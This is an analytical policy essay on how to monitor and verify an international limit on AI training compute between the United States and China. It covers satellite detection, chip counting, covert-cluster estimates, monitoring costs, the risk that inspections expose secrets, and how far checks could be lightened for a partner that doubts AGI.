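Satellites are good at finding very large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that, in the analysis behind this figure, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. According to the survey, detection is likely to get much harder at 1,000 H100-equivalents, where the cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or a supermarket's. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container.

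These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, the survey cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it describes hiding one at the top of that range as difficult.

How much this matters depends on the height of the limit. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals in the survey set theirs at 10²⁷. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a hidden cluster would reach each limit in the following time:

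| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Satellites alone might therefore give decent protection for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, at least against a state that did not try hard to hide, but they would be nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues' six layers are also meant for large projects, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times the draft treaty's limit.

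A state that doubts AGI might well commit a smaller violation than one that believes in it. A government that wanted a decisive lead from AGI would probably need an enormous project, but one that only wanted a somewhat better hacking model might need only ten times the permitted computation. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, that would take 1,000 chips less than four months. The same monitoring would then be less likely to catch the doubter than the believer. The damage would probably be smaller too, but the believing state could not simply assume that a low chance of detection came with a low value placed on cheating.

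Counting chips is an alternative to looking for buildings. The survey reports that researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but have located only 15%, partly because they looked only for the biggest sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, they attribute 1.1 million to China. According to the survey, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

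New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement. China's own factories would have to admit inspectors too, so tracking can't rely on export controls.

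The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimate of how much computing power China could secretly acquire. Its supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips, beginning a year before the *Plan A* deal starts, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's countermeasures. The project estimates with 80% confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American intelligence might still strongly suspect a diversion within that range.

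In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That makes the range 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later. Even 200,000 is well above the size at which a hidden cluster could break either limit in the table within months.

Smuggling data offer a partial check on the *Plan A* estimate. By Epoch AI's median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That is about 3% of the world's total, more than double the top of the *Plan A* range, but it would be only 0.3% if the world's stock grew tenfold, to 200 million, before the deal. Many owners might also declare smuggled chips if an amnesty made it safe. The comparison doesn't refute the *Plan A* estimate, but the percentage depends heavily on that tenfold growth.

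The AI Futures Project is not very worried about a hidden stock of this size because permitted developers would have so much more compute. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.25% of the world's total. Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project with 1.5% of the total would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. This argument works only while permitted AI keeps advancing. If a frontier limit stopped all large training runs, a hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be the biggest frontier project in the world.

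The assumption that diversion begins a year before the deal may not hold for a government that sincerely doubts AGI, because it would have little reason to set chips aside that early. If inspectors counted chips thoroughly at the start and tracked new ones afterwards, a government that changed its mind five years later would find few undeclared chips to work with. A careful initial count is therefore worthwhile even when the partner seems uninterested, and it is hard to do later because records age and chips change hands.

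### The cost in money

Monitoring devices would cost little compared with the data centres they monitor. Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Taps on the much faster connections inside it would add between 0.2% and 1.5%, even though they would record only a sample of the traffic. For a $10 billion data centre, the external taps would cost less than $1 million and the internal ones $20 million to $150 million.

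Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about *Plan A*, give similar estimates of a few billion dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% on top of the cost of each new data centre. If all of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 had gone into data centres, taps inside them would have cost between $1.3 billion and $9.8 billion. These estimates are for equipment that nobody has yet manufactured in quantity, and inspectors, analysts and delays would cost extra. Even if the real figure were several times higher, it would be hard to argue that money is the main reason to check a partner lightly.

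Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of monitoring equipment and inspectors out of their model because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. In their account, the obstacle to agreements is what the monitors learn.

### The cost in secrets

Coe and Vaynman call the problem a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. The more they see, the surer they can be that the host is complying, but the more their own government could gain by attacking the host.

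Under an agreement with inspectors, monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter the monitored state, B, from cheating. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state, A, would still rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or arm. These requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring can meet both requirements, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

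A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how doubt about AGI can affect whether a deal is possible. Let τ be the chance that A, with the help of inspectors, detects an attempt to cheat. Keeping the deal is worth 5 more to A than a conflict in which it knows only what its spies have told it, and inspections improve A's prospects in that conflict by 10τ². A will keep the deal as long as 10τ² is no more than 5, so τ can be at most 0.71. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's condition, τ had to be at least 0.68 if successful cheating would gain B 16, and at least 0.26 if it would gain B only 8. Both minimums are below 0.71, so a deal is possible in either case. But if B's sites contain twice as much that A could exploit, the maximum falls to 0.5, and a deal is possible only if cheating would gain B 8.

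A secretive partner may refuse heavy checks at any price, and an agreement is then possible only if that partner has little temptation to cheat. This is a better argument for light checks than the money they save. The believing state still has to know that the temptation is low. If it can't tell which of the two partners it faces, a τ of 0.4 might be enough for one and fail completely against the other.

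How much else an inspection reveals depends on what other work happens at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The material comes from a few large plants, which inspectors could visit without seeing much else. Assembling a weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

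*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, places AI training somewhere in between. A cluster of thousands of chips is a big industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, spies and armies. A monitor checking that a training run stayed below a threshold could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

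Cryptography might let the United States and China check each other's compliance without exposing secrets. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another party that the result is correct, without showing the data. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempted that state was to cheat. The believing state would then hardly need to know what its partner thought of AGI.

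Daley doubts that monitoring can reveal so little. A cryptographic proof can limit what one record reveals, but monitors collect many records over time and can combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. A long series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments. The monitored state also has to consider what more capable AI will be able to infer from the stored records in ten years.

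Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Improved analysis raises the chance of catching a violation, but it also increases what others might learn from each piece of data. As Daley describes it, a state that fears what others will infer restricts the data it provides. This leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other state asks for more access, and the first becomes more afraid.

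Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be, and it may vary with the kind of monitoring. A count of chips reveals the size of a country's computing industry, which foreign intelligence agencies probably know roughly already. Fingerprints of network traffic reveal when a data centre is busy. An inspector with access to the machines could learn far more. Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the monitored state can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This would work only for monitoring under the agreement, since spies would not follow its rules.

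A doubting state could admit inspectors to its large data centres at less risk if it moved its surveillance or military work to other sites. If those sites had too few chips for forbidden training, the believing state might agree to check only the number of chips there.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have disagreed before about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

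Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have a 20% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. With the costs and penalties from the earlier deterrence example, three visits would deter a government that valued secret testing at up to about 22, and seven would deter one that valued it at up to about 46. To choose between three and seven, American officials would also have had to judge how badly the Soviet Union wanted to test. More accurate seismographs would have reduced the number of ambiguous tremors but wouldn't have helped officials make that judgment.

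Daley draws here on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Evidence limits the range of plausible answers, since instruments have known error rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Some politicians also use real uncertainty for their own ends. For example, physicists knew that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be easy to do and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

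An AI agreement would bring the same disputes. Governments would have to decide what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. A government that wanted lighter checks for a doubting partner would find it particularly hard to win support at home, because it would have to tell its legislature that a 17% chance of detection was adequate when the other side was not very interested in AGI. Opponents could respond by quoting any executive from the partner country who had promised to build it. More intrusive monitoring might make the agreement easier to ratify in the believing state, but it might also make the doubting state less willing to sign.

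Joint experiments before the negotiations could reduce disagreement over monitoring. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need a much faster effort, in which laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists test what each monitoring method detects and what information it leaks. The pilots at Amodo and Lucid are a start, but a government will not learn much about how a method would perform in a hostile laboratory from a test on a rack in a friendly one.

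### Matching the checks to the partner

Monitoring's financial cost is minor compared with the risk of exposing secrets, so lighter checks should mean less access to sensitive work. There is little reason to cut back on counting chips or installing equipment, since these expose less and are hard to add quickly. Mostly, how often inspectors visit and how much the devices record should depend on the partner.

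| Likely valuation | Detection needed in the simple example | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low (20) | 17% | Intelligence, a full chip count, protection for whistleblowers, taps at the edge of large data centres, occasional inspections |
| Uncertain (20 to 100) | Up to 64% | The same, plus sampling of traffic inside data centres, regular interviews with staff and inspections at short notice |
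| High (1,000) | 95% | All six layers, every large cluster in a monitored site, and inspectors who stay there |

Matching the checks to percentages is a judgment, because no one has measured what any of these packages would achieve. It also assumes a fairly high limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, even the checks in the bottom row might miss a cluster of a few hundred chips. Lowering the limit can therefore cancel out the benefit of a partner's doubts about AGI.

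The middle row fits the evidence about China better than the top one, because China's plans, speeches and spending are consistent with valuations of AGI that differ several-fold. The middle row mainly adds more sampling and more visits. If the equipment is already in place, the added expense would be small, and the believing state would mainly lose goodwill. An agreement could start in the top row if it set triggers for moving down the table and if the chip count and the hardware were complete from the start.

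When the partner places a low value on AGI, lighter checks bring a real saving only if it has a lot to hide. If it is more open, the believing state might as well ask for the checks in the middle row.

### Must both sides accept the same checks?

The calculations so far favour checking the believing state more heavily, because it is more tempted to cheat. Few governments would sign a text that openly treated them as more likely to cheat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does impose unequal inspections, but it favours the most powerful states. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. A limit on frontier AI between the United States and China might have to impose heavier inspections on the more powerful of the two.

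Identical inspections would also burden the two sides unequally. In Coe and Vaynman's comparison, inspectors would learn little that was not already public in a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites. They would learn more from each visit to a state whose government hides much of its economy and whose army runs the relevant facilities. This suggests that equal inspections would be harder on China than on the United States. But American laboratories have the leading models, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre might have access to more that is worth stealing.

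One rule applied to both countries could still produce different amounts of checking, without either government having to admit that it was more tempted to cheat. Suppose inspectors visit one in five large data centres each year. A state that believes in AGI and has 100 centres would receive 20 visits, while a doubting state with 20 centres would receive four. A rule based on large training runs would widen the gap, because a state that sincerely saw no point in frontier AI would rarely start one.

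Such a rule is based only on what a state declares, so a state that secretly believed in AGI but pretended to doubt it would also get few visits. Both states would therefore need an equal right to demand inspections of suspicious sites, and both would have to go through the same initial chip count. The doubting state might never use its right to inspect, but it should have it anyway because it may later come to care what its rival is building.

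### Signing nothing, or signing less

The R Street Institute would avoid the problem by not agreeing to any enforceable limits. It argues that AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage, that outsiders cannot distinguish a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules, and that a country that restrains its own companies lets others catch up. It advised the Trump administration instead to keep talking to China, look for shared concerns and set up channels for managing a crisis, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is close to what it recommended.

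Part of the R Street Institute's argument is too strong, because training computation leaves traces, even though it is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Daley defends monitoring it in the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. The argument is stronger for small clusters and research into better methods, where outsiders may see no difference between compliance and cheating.

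A weakly checked agreement can be worse than none, depending on the partner. In the earlier example, an undetected violation costs the believing state 1,000 and having no agreement costs it 300. Light checks cost 5 and have a 17% chance of catching a partner with a valuation of 100, so signing is better only if the chance of facing such a partner is below about 35%. Checks that cost 20 and have a 64% chance of catching a violation would make that partner comply. The remaining danger is a secret believer with a valuation of 1,000, and signing is better if the chance of facing one is below about 78%. The R Street Institute's advice is therefore sound for a believing state that can get only light checks and seriously doubts its partner, but it is much less persuasive if stronger monitoring is available.

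Daley proposes a smaller agreement than a frontier limit. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter. A jointly run technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The aim is to give each side warning, so the checks must work during training, before a model has been finished and copied.

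This would suit a doubting state because it could keep training whatever it liked. Its temptation to cheat would therefore depend only on what it gained from secrecy. If keeping a run secret were worth 15 to it and cost an extra 10, a 9% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. The agreement would also avoid the R Street Institute's main objection, since it would not hold back American companies.

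The believing state is harder to satisfy. Daley expects a warning agreement to work only if neither side thinks a small, temporary lead would become permanent. A government that is ahead and expects AGI to bring lasting dominance would give up the surprise it was counting on by signing. If secrecy were worth 900 to it, deterring it from cheating would take a 95% chance of detection, and it would probably refuse to sign. A believing state that was behind would have more reason to want the warning.

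A believing state that fears AGI itself would get less than it wants, because warning of a dangerous training run does not stop the run. It might still accept the agreement for the information. Both countries could use their chips as they pleased, so the declared runs would show what each chose to do with them. That is the best evidence for distinguishing a state that doubts AGI from one that is merely short of chips. The two governments would also be testing the monitoring equipment on each other's data centres before they had to rely on it. The R Street Institute warns that talks can drift into binding limits in this way, which is what a government that feared AGI would hope for.
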